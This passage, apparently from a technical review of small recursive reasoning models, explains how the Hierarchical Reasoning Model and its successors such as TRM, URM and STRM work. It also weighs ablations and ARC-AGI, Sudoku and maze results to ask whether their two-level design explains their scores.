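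More recent work makes the chunks more flexible. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) trains a version of ConceptMoE at several compression ratios, so the same model can use more or less computation. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) adapts a byte-level model with learned boundaries to predict several bytes at once.

### Does the slow level direct the fast one?

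All of these networks have a slower level, but that level could help just by remembering what came before, without holding a plan. The connections between levels show how a slow level could direct a fast one. In the clockwork network, the slow modules can influence the fast ones but receive nothing from them. In Chung and colleagues' network, a slow layer collects summaries from below and passes context back down. In H-Net, each output of the main network affects every byte until the next boundary. The main network therefore directs the bytes in a weak sense, but a chunk is only about as long as a word, and the model is trained to predict just the next byte. Hwang and colleagues expect further levels to represent clauses and sentences, and suggest that H-Net might reason better over its own concepts than over tokens. Their tests involve little multi-step reasoning, and their evidence about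 what the levels represent comes from looking at where the boundaries fall.

A causal intervention could provide better evidence if researchers found the part of the slow state that represents something still to come, such as a contrast in the next clause, and changed only that part. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, the change should affect both the later clause and the words that lead up to it. Swapping in the whole slow state from another text wouldn't be enough, because it would also bring in a different summary of the past, which would change the output even if the state contained no plan.

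Kobayashi and colleagues' controller comes closest to passing such a test, because its slowly changing codes could steer the simulated ant, though only weakly. But the researchers trained that network specifically to control another one. A slow clock or a learned boundary doesn't automatically create such a controller.

A slow state can also improve results without directing or summarising anything. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, intermediate results reach the answer only through the slow module's state, which delays them. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, argue that this delay regularises the network, making it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles. Their model replaces the two states with one whose parts change at different rates, and it matches or beats a simplified successor of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on several kinds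 of puzzle.

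## How does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast part and a slow part, like the networks in the previous section. It receives a whole puzzle at once and revises its answer for every cell in parallel, whereas those networks move through a text from left to right. Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, and Tsinghua University published it in June 2025. They are a different group from the researchers who developed planning tokens.

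### Two states and their updates

A program flattens the puzzle grid into a sequence of tokens, one for each cell. An input network turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers, and these vectors make up x, the model's representation of the puzzle. The model also keeps a low-level state, z_L, and a high-level state, z_H, both with the same shape as x. In a Sudoku, each of the 81 cells therefore has its own vector in each of x, z_L and z_H.

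Both states start from random numbers that the researchers draw once and reuse for every puzzle. Two modules, f_L and f_H, update the states. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes each module as a four-layer Transformer in which every cell can attend to every other. The modules have the same design but separate weights, and the whole model has about 27 million parameters.

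The model works in N cycles of T steps each. At step i, the updates are:

z_L(i) = f_L( z_L(i − 1), z_H(i − 1), x )

z_H(i) = f_H( z_H(i − 1), z_L(i) ) if i is a multiple of T, and otherwise z_H(i) = z_H(i − 1)

After the last step, an output network calculates the answer from the high-level state:

answer = f_O( z_H(N × T) )

Each module adds its inputs together before processing them. The puzzle x goes only into f_L, so information about it can reach z_H only through z_L. The answer depends on z_L only through z_H. Information flows both ways between the levels, unlike in the clockwork network.

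### Six calls per segment

The models that produced the main scores used two cycles of two steps each, so the fast state changed only twice as often as the slow one. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) lists, in order, the calls in a segment, which is one full pass through these cycles. The last column of the table shows which calls backpropagation passes through during training.

| Call | Step | Module | Inputs | Errors traced back? |
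|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | f_L | z_L, z_H, x | No |
| 2 | 2 | f_L | z_L, z_H, x | No |
| 3 | 2 | f_H | z_H, z_L | No |
| 4 | 3 | f_L | z_L, updated z_H, x | No |
| 5 | 4 | f_L | z_L, same z_H, x | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | f_H | z_H, z_L | Yes |

The output network then produces a complete answer. The model can stop there or continue this outer loop with another segment, which starts from the final values of both states. Sixteen segments take 96 calls, 64 to f_L and 32 to f_H. Each module has four layers, so the puzzle's representation can pass through 384 layers in sequence, compared with eight in a Transformer of the same size that answers in one pass.

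Jolicoeur-Martineau's pseudocode for the model ends the loop one low-level update too early, so a model rebuilt from it would make only five calls instead of six. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) repeat this pseudocode with other variable names in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Rodrigues and Kang count four low-level and two high-level updates per segment, which agrees with the trace above.

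Wang and colleagues argue that HRM could carry out any computation given enough memory and time. But the tested models are limited to 16 segments, so they have a fixed maximum depth, as ordinary Transformers do, although HRM's is much larger.

### Restarting a process that has settled

A recurrent network can stop making progress long before its last step. As its hidden state approaches a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, each step changes it less.

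Wang and colleagues claim that HRM avoids this through "hierarchical convergence". During a cycle, z_H stays the same and z_L settles towards a fixed point that depends on z_H. The slow update then changes z_H, which moves the fixed point, so z_L starts to change again.

A made-up example with single numbers shows the effect. Suppose the fast update is:

new z_L = 0.5 × old z_L + z_H

If z_H is 1 and z_L starts at 0, the fast updates take z_L to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each change is half the size of the previous one, and z_L approaches a fixed point of 2. If the slow update then raises z_H to 3, the fixed point moves to 6, and the next fast step takes z_L from 1.875 to about 3.94. Wang and colleagues call this a reset of the fast module, but the model doesn't erase z_L.

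As evidence, the HRM paper reports how much the states changed at each step. The changes in z_L shrank within each cycle and jumped after each slow update to z_H, while the changes in an ordinary recurrent network soon fell to nearly zero. But as Jolicoeur-Martineau points out, the model measured had seven cycles of seven steps. With two steps per cycle, z_L has little time to settle before z_H changes.

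The jumps show that the slow state, z_H, affects the fast one, but not that z_H holds a strategy, because almost any change in z_H would move the fixed point.

### The one-step gradient

Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by tracing errors back through every update. This requires storing all the intermediate states, so memory use grows with the number of steps. HRM's training traces errors only through the last call to f_H, the last call to f_L and the input network. It treats the results of earlier calls as constants, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

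Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with the mathematics of fixed points. Let F be one full cycle, which turns one high-level state into the next, and let θ be the weights. At a fixed point z*, another cycle changes nothing:

z* = F(z*, θ)

Training needs to know how z* would change if the weights changed. The weights affect the right-hand side directly, and also indirectly through z*, so differentiating both sides gives:

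dz*/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + J × dz*/dθ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the state before the cycle on the state after it. Solving for dz*/dθ gives:

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂θ

Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. Inverting I − J takes a lot of computation when the state is large. If the effects of earlier cycles fade, the inverse equals the series I + J + J² + J³ + … The first term is the effect of the weights in the last cycle, the second is their effect through the cycle before it, and so on. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term.

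A state of one number makes it easier to see how much this approximation leaves out. If F(z) = 0.5z + θ, then J is 0.5 and the fixed point is 2θ, so raising θ by 0.01 raises the fixed point by 0.02. The exact factor is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, but the approximation uses 1. If J is 0.9, the fixed point is 10θ and the exact factor is 10, but the approximation still uses 1. Keeping four terms of the series would give 1.88 in the first case, which is close to 2, but only 3.44 in the second.

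In these examples the approximation gets the direction of the gradient right and only its size wrong, which larger training steps could make up for. With more than one number, the direction can also be wrong. Suppose the error depends equally on two numbers, one with J = 0.5 and the other with J = 0.9, each with its own weight like θ. The exact gradient is proportional to (2, 10) and the approximation to (1, 1), which points about 34 degrees away. A small training step based on the approximation still reduces the error, but it changes the second weight too little relative to the first.

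The approximation is therefore least accurate for information that persists strongly from cycle to cycle, as a long-lasting plan would. The derivation also requires the state to have reached a fixed point, which Jolicoeur-Martineau considers unlikely after so few steps.

### Learning after every segment

With deep supervision, training compares the model's answer after each segment with the correct solution, calculates a loss and adjusts the weights. Training then detaches the two states, so the next segment starts from their values but sends no error signal back through them.

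Detaching the states saves a lot of computation. Ren and Liu (2026) explain in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that tracing every segment's loss back to the start would make the computation grow with the square of the number of segments. For 16 segments, it would take 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 backward passes through a segment. With detached states, it takes 16, and each covers only two of the six calls.

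In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) compare HRM's training method to that of diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. HRM similarly learns to get from a half-finished state to the solution, but it produces that state itself, without added noise. They think this similarity makes the method less novel than it looks to researchers who work on recurrent networks.

Deep supervision also affects what the high-level state, z_H, is likely to contain. The loss after every segment measures only how well z_H produces the finished grid, so any plan or subgoal in z_H would be a by-product of learning to give the answer. Because the states are detached between segments, a segment also isn't trained directly to produce a state that only helps later. Useful intermediate states can still develop, since every segment uses the same weights and training makes them better at improving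 whatever state they receive.

### Learning when to stop

Running 16 segments on every training puzzle would be slow, so the model learns when to halt. A small output layer uses the final z_H to calculate two values between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. Training adjusts them with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. Halting earns 1 if every cell is correct and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns nothing immediately, so its value comes from what the model could do after the next segment:

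target for halting = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

target for continuing = the larger of the two values after the next segment

For example, suppose the answer after segment 3 is wrong. After segment 4, the model gives halting a value of 0.8 and continuing a value of 0.6. The targets for segment 3 are then 0 for halting and 0.8 for continuing, so training makes the model more likely to continue from similar states. At the segment limit, the target for continuing is just the next halting value.

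The model halts when the halting value is higher than the continuing value, or when it reaches the limit. Training sometimes sets a random minimum number of segments so that the model also performs longer runs. When the model halts on a puzzle, a new puzzle takes its place in the batch.

The rewards include no penalty for extra segments. If the model has the right answer and would keep it, halting and continuing are both worth 1, so perfect estimates of these values would give no reason to stop early. In practice, the model did stop early, averaging fewer than two segments per puzzle when training on Sudoku, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau. But the official code uses up part of the computation saved, because each update needs a second forward pass to calculate the target for continuing.

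Ge and colleagues found that the released code nearly always runs the maximum number of segments during testing, so the learned stopping rule has almost no effect. When they changed the code to use the rule, the model was no more accurate than when it ran every segment. Wang and colleagues report that a Sudoku model trained with a limit of eight segments became more accurate when the limit was raised to 16 at test time. Extra segments made little difference on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about finding rules.

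### The comparison with the brain

Wang and colleagues present HRM as inspired by the brain, where higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods and feedback connections refine it. They cite slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100) as signs of different timescales, but say the two modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms. They also argue that the brain could more plausibly use something like the one-step gradient than backpropagation through time, because the one-step gradient doesn't require replaying a long history of activity.

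To support the analogy, they measured how many dimensions each state uses. Their measure, the participation ratio, starts from the variance of the states along each of their main directions of variation:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If four directions each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 16 / 4 = 4. If one direction has a variance of 9, another has 1 and the rest have none, it is 100 / 82, or about 1.2. A high ratio therefore means that the variation is spread over many directions. The researchers recorded both states while the model solved 100 Sudokus:

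| Model | z_H | z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 89.95 | 30.22 |
| Untrained | 40.75 | 42.09 |

The trained model's high-level state had about three times the participation ratio (a measure of effective dimensionality) of its low-level state. Wang and colleagues compare this with mouse cortex, where they put the participation ratio of higher areas at about 2.25 times that of lower areas. They suggest that the model has discovered "a fundamental organizational principle", though they stress that the evidence is only correlational.

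The untrained control shows that the difference comes from training, but not that z_H is more abstract. The ratio for z_H rose as the researchers increased the number of puzzles from 10 to 100, while the ratio for z_L stayed about the same. A simple explanation is that z_H has to produce a different solution for each puzzle, so it varies more when there are more puzzles. A state that kept only what many puzzles have in common might well vary less.

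Jolicoeur-Martineau objects more generally that the original paper relies on biological arguments and has no ablation table, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the model help and why.

### Sudokus, mazes and grid puzzles

The researchers tested HRM on three kinds of puzzle and trained it separately for each, starting from random weights and without pretraining on text.

Sudoku-Extreme contains unusually hard Sudokus. A solver program called tdoku guesses and backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. The training set has 1,000 puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the test set has 423,000. Before training, a program makes 1,000 variations of each training puzzle, for example by swapping digits throughout the grid. Rodrigues and Kang report that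 the expanded training set has 1,001,000 puzzles.

Maze-Hard has mazes of 30 by 30 cells whose shortest paths are more than 110 steps long. The model must mark a shortest path from start to goal. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing, and made no variations of them.

ARC-AGI tests whether a system can work out an unstated rule from a few examples. Each task has two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The system then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the right output. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

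The "1,000 examples" for ARC-AGI-1 are tasks, not single pairs of grids. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, counts 960 of them: 400 training tasks, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which the researchers then test the model. Training uses the evaluation tasks' example pairs but not the outputs the model has to find, so ARC Prize doesn't regard this as a leak of the answers. A program again makes up to 1,000 variations of each task by rotating or flipping the grids and changing their colours.

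When HRM answers, it receives only the new input grid and a learned vector that identifies the task and its variation, not the task's examples. Training has to store the task's rule in that vector and in the weights, so the model can't attempt a task that was missing from its training. A language model, by contrast, can read a new task's examples in its prompt. For its final answers, HRM solves 1,000 variations of the test input. A program then reverses each variation in the outputs and submits the two most common results.

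### Which scores came from 1,000 examples?

The table gives the original scores in percent, as Jolicoeur-Martineau lists them. The one-pass Transformer has the same number of parameters as HRM. OpenAI's o3-mini-high did best of the language models in the original comparison, which also included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7.

| Puzzles | HRM | One-pass Transformer | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
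| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

These results are striking for such a small network, but they don't match the original paper's abstract, in which Wang and colleagues write that HRM achieved "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudokus and large mazes with only 1,000 training samples. The near-perfect Sudoku results come from training on Sudoku-Extreme-Full, which has 3,831,994 puzzles. The researchers used this set for their charts on depth, convergence and halting, and for the measurement of dimensions. They used the set of 1,000 only for the chart that compares HRM with language models. Ren and Liu, and Es'kin and Smorkalov, also give 55.0% as HRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. Wang and colleagues describe no larger training set for the mazes, and HRM's 74.5% on them is not nearly perfect.

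On the larger Sudoku set, a one-pass Transformer of HRM's size reached only 16.9%. Adding layers to Transformers helped until the gains levelled off, but making them wider didn't. This fits the idea that hard Sudokus need many operations in sequence. But HRM also differs from these Transformers in how it learns, so its advantage may not come from having two levels.

The comparison with language models is harder to interpret, because HRM was trained specifically for each kind of puzzle, while the language models were general-purpose systems. HRM's lead on ARC-AGI didn't last. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau listed Grok-4 at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system built around Grok-4 at 79.6% and 29.4%. Language models have since scored far higher. HRM's 40.3% comes from public tasks, and it scored 32% when ARC Prize ran it on hidden ones.

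## What explains the puzzle scores of these small models?

Wang and colleagues credited HRM's scores to its two-speed design. But HRM also uses an outer loop, a learned label for every ARC-AGI task and many variations of its training puzzles, and the original paper has no ablation that separates the effects of these parts. In August 2025, ARC Prize published an ablation that changed one part at a time.

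### A score on hidden tasks

ARC Prize first tested HRM on hidden tasks, so Wang and colleagues could not have tuned the model to them. HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with the reported 41% on public ones. It solved 2% of 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize called the 32% score impressive for such a small model but didn't regard the 2% score as meaningful progress.

ARC Prize described the nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 as on the high side of normal. It has not matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty, and with only 100 tasks, sampling error alone is about nine points either way. A model that had overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less.

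The ARC-AGI-1 run took more than nine hours and cost $148.50, mainly because HRM had to train on the hidden tasks' example pairs before it could answer. The 32% score therefore shows that the training procedure works on new tasks, not that a trained model can solve them without further training.

### The outer loop matters more than the two modules

ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters and changed nothing else. The Transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its training settings. The table shows the accuracies (%) that Jolicoeur-Martineau gives for these experiments. The Transformer's score with one segment is approximate, because ARC Prize says only that it matched HRM's.

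| Model | One segment | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of equal size | about 19 | 35.7 |
| HRM | 19 | 39.0 |

The outer loop roughly doubled accuracy, and the first refinement, from one segment to two, added 13 points. HRM did better than the Transformer with more than one segment, but the gap narrowed as the number of segments grew. HRM also does more computation in each segment, which may explain part of its lead. Using more or fewer than two fast or slow updates made HRM less accurate.

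The outer loop probably explains most of the 19-point gap between HRM and a Transformer of the same size in the original paper. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% for HRM and 21.0% for the Transformer, but that Transformer answered in one pass, without the loop. A Transformer with the loop reached 35.7%.

Most of the loop's benefit comes from training. ARC Prize found that a model trained with up to 16 segments scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one, when both answered after a single segment. Running more segments at test time had a smaller effect.

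Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), Jolicoeur-Martineau's single-network successor to HRM, with about 7 million parameters. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, they took a version of TRM released by ARC Prize and decoded its answer after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step, 40.50% after the fourth, and the same after the sixth. The steps seem to be updates within a segment, and the paper doesn't give the number of segments, so the first answer may already have involved several passes through the network.

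Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that training over several steps may still help the network learn to give a good first answer, which would fit ARC Prize's result for HRM. Both results are harder to reconcile with a plan that the model carries out one subgoal per segment, because such a model should lose most of its accuracy if stopped after the first segment.

### A label instead of the examples

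HRM receives a learned vector for each ARC-AGI task instead of the task's examples. A program splits the task into separate pairs of input and output grids and gives each pair a puzzle identifier, which combines a code for the task with a code for the variation. HRM uses this identifier to look up the vector in a large table.

Suppose a task has two example pairs and one test input, and its rule is to mirror the grid. During training, HRM receives the first example's input with the task's vector and has to produce the first example's output. It then does the same for the second example. Training adjusts both the network's weights and the vector after each error. At test time, HRM receives the test input with the same vector, and the vector and weights together have to encode the mirroring rule.

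Because every variation of every task has its own vector, the table is much larger than the network. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) count 448.7 million parameters in the table and 27.3 million in HRM's network. At 512 numbers per vector, the table holds about 876,000 vectors, or roughly 900 for each of the 960 tasks. The usual figure of 27 million parameters leaves out the table. The model uses only one vector at a time, so the table adds almost no computation, but it gives the model a lot of room to store information about particular tasks.

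TRM uses the same kind of table. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank identifier or one from another task, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. This isn't very surprising, because the identifier is the model's only information about which rule to apply. A language model would probably do very badly too if its prompt left out the examples.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the vector may work as a key to a stored program, which the shared network then carries out. They call this a hypothesis because they measured only the model's answers, not its hidden states.

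### Training on the test tasks without seeing the answers

HRM learns the rule of each test task by adjusting its parameters on that task's examples before it answers, which is a form of test-time training. ARC Prize compares HRM to CompressARC, a method by Liao and Gu that trains on one puzzle at a time without pretraining.

Training on the examples doesn't leak the test answers, which stay out of the training data. A person or a language model gets the same examples, and memorising their outputs wouldn't solve the test input, which usually needs a different output. Other ARC-AGI systems train on the examples too. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that for language models, temporary weight updates have worked better on such tasks than only putting the examples in the prompt. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that refine a solution separately for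 each task as the defining theme of work in 2025.

Roye-Azar and colleagues rule out a leak for a different reason, saying that the evaluation and training identifiers don't overlap. This conflicts with ARC Prize and with Neri and colleagues, who both say that training includes the evaluation tasks' examples. The experiment with wrong identifiers also suggests an overlap. If the model had never trained on the evaluation identifiers, the correct ones should have been as useless as the random ones.

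The drawback is that HRM can't attempt a new task until someone adds the task's identifiers and trains the model on its examples. *How to Train Your HRM* studies pretraining on the available tasks, fine-tuning on the test tasks, and training a specialised model for each task, to find ways to make the most of limited computing time at this stage.

### How much do other tasks help?

To find out how much HRM learns from other tasks, ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, leaving out the 400 training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks. Accuracy fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's score comes from "memorizing solutions" for the evaluation tasks. "Solutions" must mean the tasks' rules, since the model never trains on the answers.

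In this experiment, the model could still apply what it learned from one evaluation task to another. A stricter test would train a separate model on each task. ARC Prize did not have time to run that test but guessed that accuracy would be close to CompressARC's 21%. If that guess is right, about half of HRM's 41% depends on learning from other tasks, which is more than the "limited" benefit ARC Prize describes. CompressARC is also an uncertain guide to HRM's accuracy, because it is a different system and ARC Prize later gave CompressARC's own accuracy as roughly 20% to 34%.

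### Variations and voting

Variations of HRM's training tasks were essential, but fewer than 1,000 per task were enough. ARC Prize found that 300 gave nearly the best accuracy and 30 came within 4% of it.

Variations also help when the model answers, because HRM and TRM take a vote over many versions of the test input. After a program reverses the variations, correct outputs all become the same grid, while mistakes tend to differ. For example, if 300 of 1,000 outputs agree on the right grid and the other 700 are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right grid can still win.

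Roye-Azar and colleagues found that voting over 1,000 variations raised TRM's accuracy from 29.25% to 40.00%, but ARC Prize reported that variations at test time had a limited effect on HRM. These findings may be compatible, because Roye-Azar and colleagues compared 1,000 votes with a single answer, while ARC Prize reduced the number of votes. A fairly small number of votes could provide most of the benefit.

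In a separate experiment, Roye-Azar and colleagues trained two TRMs for 0.3% of the usual schedule. The model trained with variations produced the right grid at least once in 1,000 attempts for 1.63% of tasks, though its top answer was never right. The model trained without them scored 0.38% on both measures. Variations may first widen the range of answers, which voting can use later, but 1.63% is only six or seven tasks.

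### The original authors' response

In a conversation summarised by ARC Prize, the HRM team said that letting the model read a task's examples directly, instead of using identifiers, would be a complex engineering problem. They also said they had compared the two approaches in earlier versions. Reading the examples worked well with larger ARC-like datasets, but identifiers did significantly better with the small amount of data in ARC itself. ARC Prize did not try to reproduce this comparison.

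A later model supports the first part of that answer. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway that also reasons in its hidden states. It reads a task's examples in sequence and stores information about them in memory, so it needs no identifiers and no training on the evaluation tasks. It solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks within two attempts, compared with HRM's 41%. Its training data included several other collections of ARC-style puzzles, some of them private, which fits the HRM team's experience with larger datasets. Many details of the model are proprietary, and the outside researchers who checked the score are also co-authors of the paper.

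The explanation about identifiers doesn't address the finding that an ordinary Transformer did almost as well as the two modules. Sapient has continued to credit the design. In *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk*, Roytburg (2025) quotes Sapient co-founder William Chen as saying that "a change in the architecture" gave the model its reasoning depth. The November 2025 article doesn't mention ARC Prize's experiments.

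### Do the findings apply to Sudoku and mazes?

Both studies tested only ARC-AGI, and several of their findings don't apply to the other puzzles. All Sudokus have the same rules, and the task in every maze is to find a shortest path, so the model doesn't need an identifier to select the right rule. The test puzzles also come without worked examples to train on, so HRM's 55% on Sudoku-Extreme can't come from the kind of test-time training it uses for ARC-AGI. The findings about variations don't apply to the mazes either, because Wang and colleagues used no variations of them.

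Repeated computation seems to matter more for Sudoku than for ARC-AGI. Wang and colleagues found that running extra segments at test time improved HRM's Sudoku accuracy but made little difference on ARC-AGI. When Jolicoeur-Martineau cut the recursion inside each of TRM's segments from 42 layers of depth to 12, the model's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 73.7%, even with the outer loop in place. This is probably because a hard Sudoku requires a long search, while many ARC-AGI rules take only a few operations to apply once the model has learned them.

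A need for more computation is not evidence that the computation should run at two speeds. Testing whether two speeds help on Sudoku would require comparing HRM with a Transformer that has the same outer loop and uses about the same amount of computation. ARC Prize made this comparison, but only on ARC-AGI.

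## Are two levels better than one in small recursive models?

HRM's two levels have separate weights, separate states and different update rates, and an outer loop repeats the whole process. Later experiments removed different combinations of these features, so a model with "one level" may still have two states or two speeds. ARC Prize had already shown that HRM depends heavily on the outer loop, and the later one-level models kept it.

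### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in October 2025. It keeps two states but updates both with a single two-layer network. The high-level state becomes the answer state, y, because the output layer reads the answer from it. The low-level state becomes the working state, z. With x for the puzzle, one cycle has seven calls to the network f:

new z = f(x + y + z), six times

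new y = f(y + z), once

The input contains the puzzle only when the network updates z, and this difference is enough for one set of weights to do both jobs.

A TRM segment has three cycles, or 21 calls of two layers each, which makes 42 layers, compared with 24 in HRM. The first two cycles only improve the states. In the third, training traces errors back through all seven calls, whereas in HRM it traces them through only the last two. TRM also learns a simpler halting rule, which predicts whether the current answer is correct and needs no second forward pass. It is tested with a running average of its training weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

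Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the two states without appealing to a hierarchy. The model keeps its current answer in y and the working that led to it in z. With only y, it would lose that working, and with only z, it would have to store the answer in space it needs for the working.

TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters, while HRM scored 55.0% with 27 million. This version of TRM replaces attention with a layer that mixes the grid's cells using fixed learned weights. It suits Sudoku but scored 0% on mazes. A 7-million-parameter version with attention outscored HRM by 85.3% to 74.5% on Maze-Hard, 44.6% to 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% to 5.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

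### Which changes raised the score?

Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed TRM in various ways and measured its accuracy (%) on Sudoku-Extreme:

| Change to TRM | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4 |
| HRM's halting rule | 86.1 |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4 |
| No averaging of the weights | 79.9 |
| Four layers, with fewer updates per cycle | 79.5 |
| Seven states | 77.6 |
| Attention | 74.7 |
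| One state | 71.9 |
| One-step gradient | 56.5 |

Switching TRM back to HRM's one-step gradient removed nearly all of its lead. But the longer gradient may not explain the whole improvement, because the effects overlap and the losses in the table add up to far more than the 32 points between the two models. Attention also matters, and HRM uses it, so the closest comparison is between HRM's 55.0% and the 74.7% of TRM with attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau also gave HRM more recursion by making its segments longer, but this didn't close the gap, and HRM never scored above 62.3%.

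The five-point gain from sharing one network may come from having fewer parameters rather than from the sharing itself. Two networks have twice as many parameters, and the four-layer result suggests that larger networks overfit when trained on only 1,000 puzzles.

The one-state and seven-state variants changed the update rates as well as the number of states, so their results don't show whether two is the right number of states. With a single state, every call is the same kind of update, so no part changes more slowly than the rest. The seven-state version is called "multi-scale", but its pseudocode updates every state exactly once per cycle, so all seven run at the same speed.

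The results are also noisy. When Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice with different random seeds, the best checkpoints scored 88.4% and 88.1%, but the final weights scored 70.0% and 84.6%. A gap of five or even fifteen points could therefore depend partly on when training stops.

### What each experiment removed

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) tested design choices from HRM and its successors in a common code base. The table compares one of the paper's experiments with others that removed part of the hierarchy. The model by Glass and colleagues has a single state with slow and fast parts.

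| Study | Removed | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | Separate weights | Two states, two rates | Sudoku accuracy rose from 82.4% to 87.4% |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | Second state, slower rate | Shared weights | Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9% |
| Ge and colleagues | High-level weights, state and rate | Total number of layers | Similar accuracy to HRM in less than half the time |
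| *Universal Reasoning Model* | Second state, slower rate | Repeated use of the same layers | 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1, the same as TRM |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | Separate weights | Two states, two rates, number of parameters | Better on two tasks, slightly worse on two, level on one |
| Glass and colleagues | Second state | Slow and fast rates | Best Sudoku accuracy rose from 88.3% to 92.1% |

Ge and colleagues gave HRM's low-level module all eight layers and removed the high-level module and its state. The new model learned as well as HRM or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They show the learning comparison in training curves but give no table of final accuracies.

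This result is compatible with TRM's loss of 15 points with a single state, because the two experiments had different starting points. The single-state TRM still scored 71.9%, well ahead of HRM's 55.0%, so a model with one state can match HRM and still fall short of the two-state TRM. HRM may have made poor use of its second state, perhaps because its training traced errors back through so few calls.

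The Universal Reasoning Model (URM) is a looped model that applies the same four layers eight times per segment. It solved 53.8% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks with one attempt, compared with 40.0% for TRM and 34.4% for HRM in the same paper's reruns. URM's lead comes from two other changes rather than from having one level. A plain version of the loop scored 40.0%, the same as TRM. Tracing errors through only the later loops raised this to 45.3%, and adding a small convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, raised it to 53.8%. The tie with TRM may still overstate how well the plain loop performs, because URM has twice as many layers as TRM and, according to Glass and colleagues, trains for twice as many epochs.

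The URM paper provides better evidence that repeating layers helps than it does for or against a hierarchy. A Transformer with 32 different layers scored only 23.75%, although it needs the same computation as four layers applied eight times and had eight times as many parameters.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues ran a fairer test of separate weights, because they matched the number of parameters. Shared weights worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate weights were slightly better on Sudoku and on the Game of Life, in which the model predicts a grid of cells after a given number of steps. There was almost no difference on an arithmetic task. They conclude in their abstract that "an explicit hierarchical architecture is not needed", but both versions still had two states that changed at different rates, so the test shows only that separate weights are unnecessary. Their final model scored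 98.4% on Sudoku, but it trained on the full set of puzzles, so this isn't comparable with TRM's 87.4%.

### One state with many speeds

If TRM's answer state helps mainly by changing slowly, as Glass and colleagues argue, a single state should work as long as part of it is slow. Their Simpler Tiny Recursive Model (STRM) has one state, s, with 512 numbers, or channels, for each cell. After every call, each channel moves part of the way towards the network's new output:

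new s = (1 − a) × old s + a × output

The rate a is different for each channel, from 1 for the fastest to 1/49 for the slowest. Suppose the output has been 0 for a long time, then changes to 10 and stays there. Three channels with different rates would contain these values:

| Rate | After 1 call | After 7 calls | After 21 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/7 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 1/49 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

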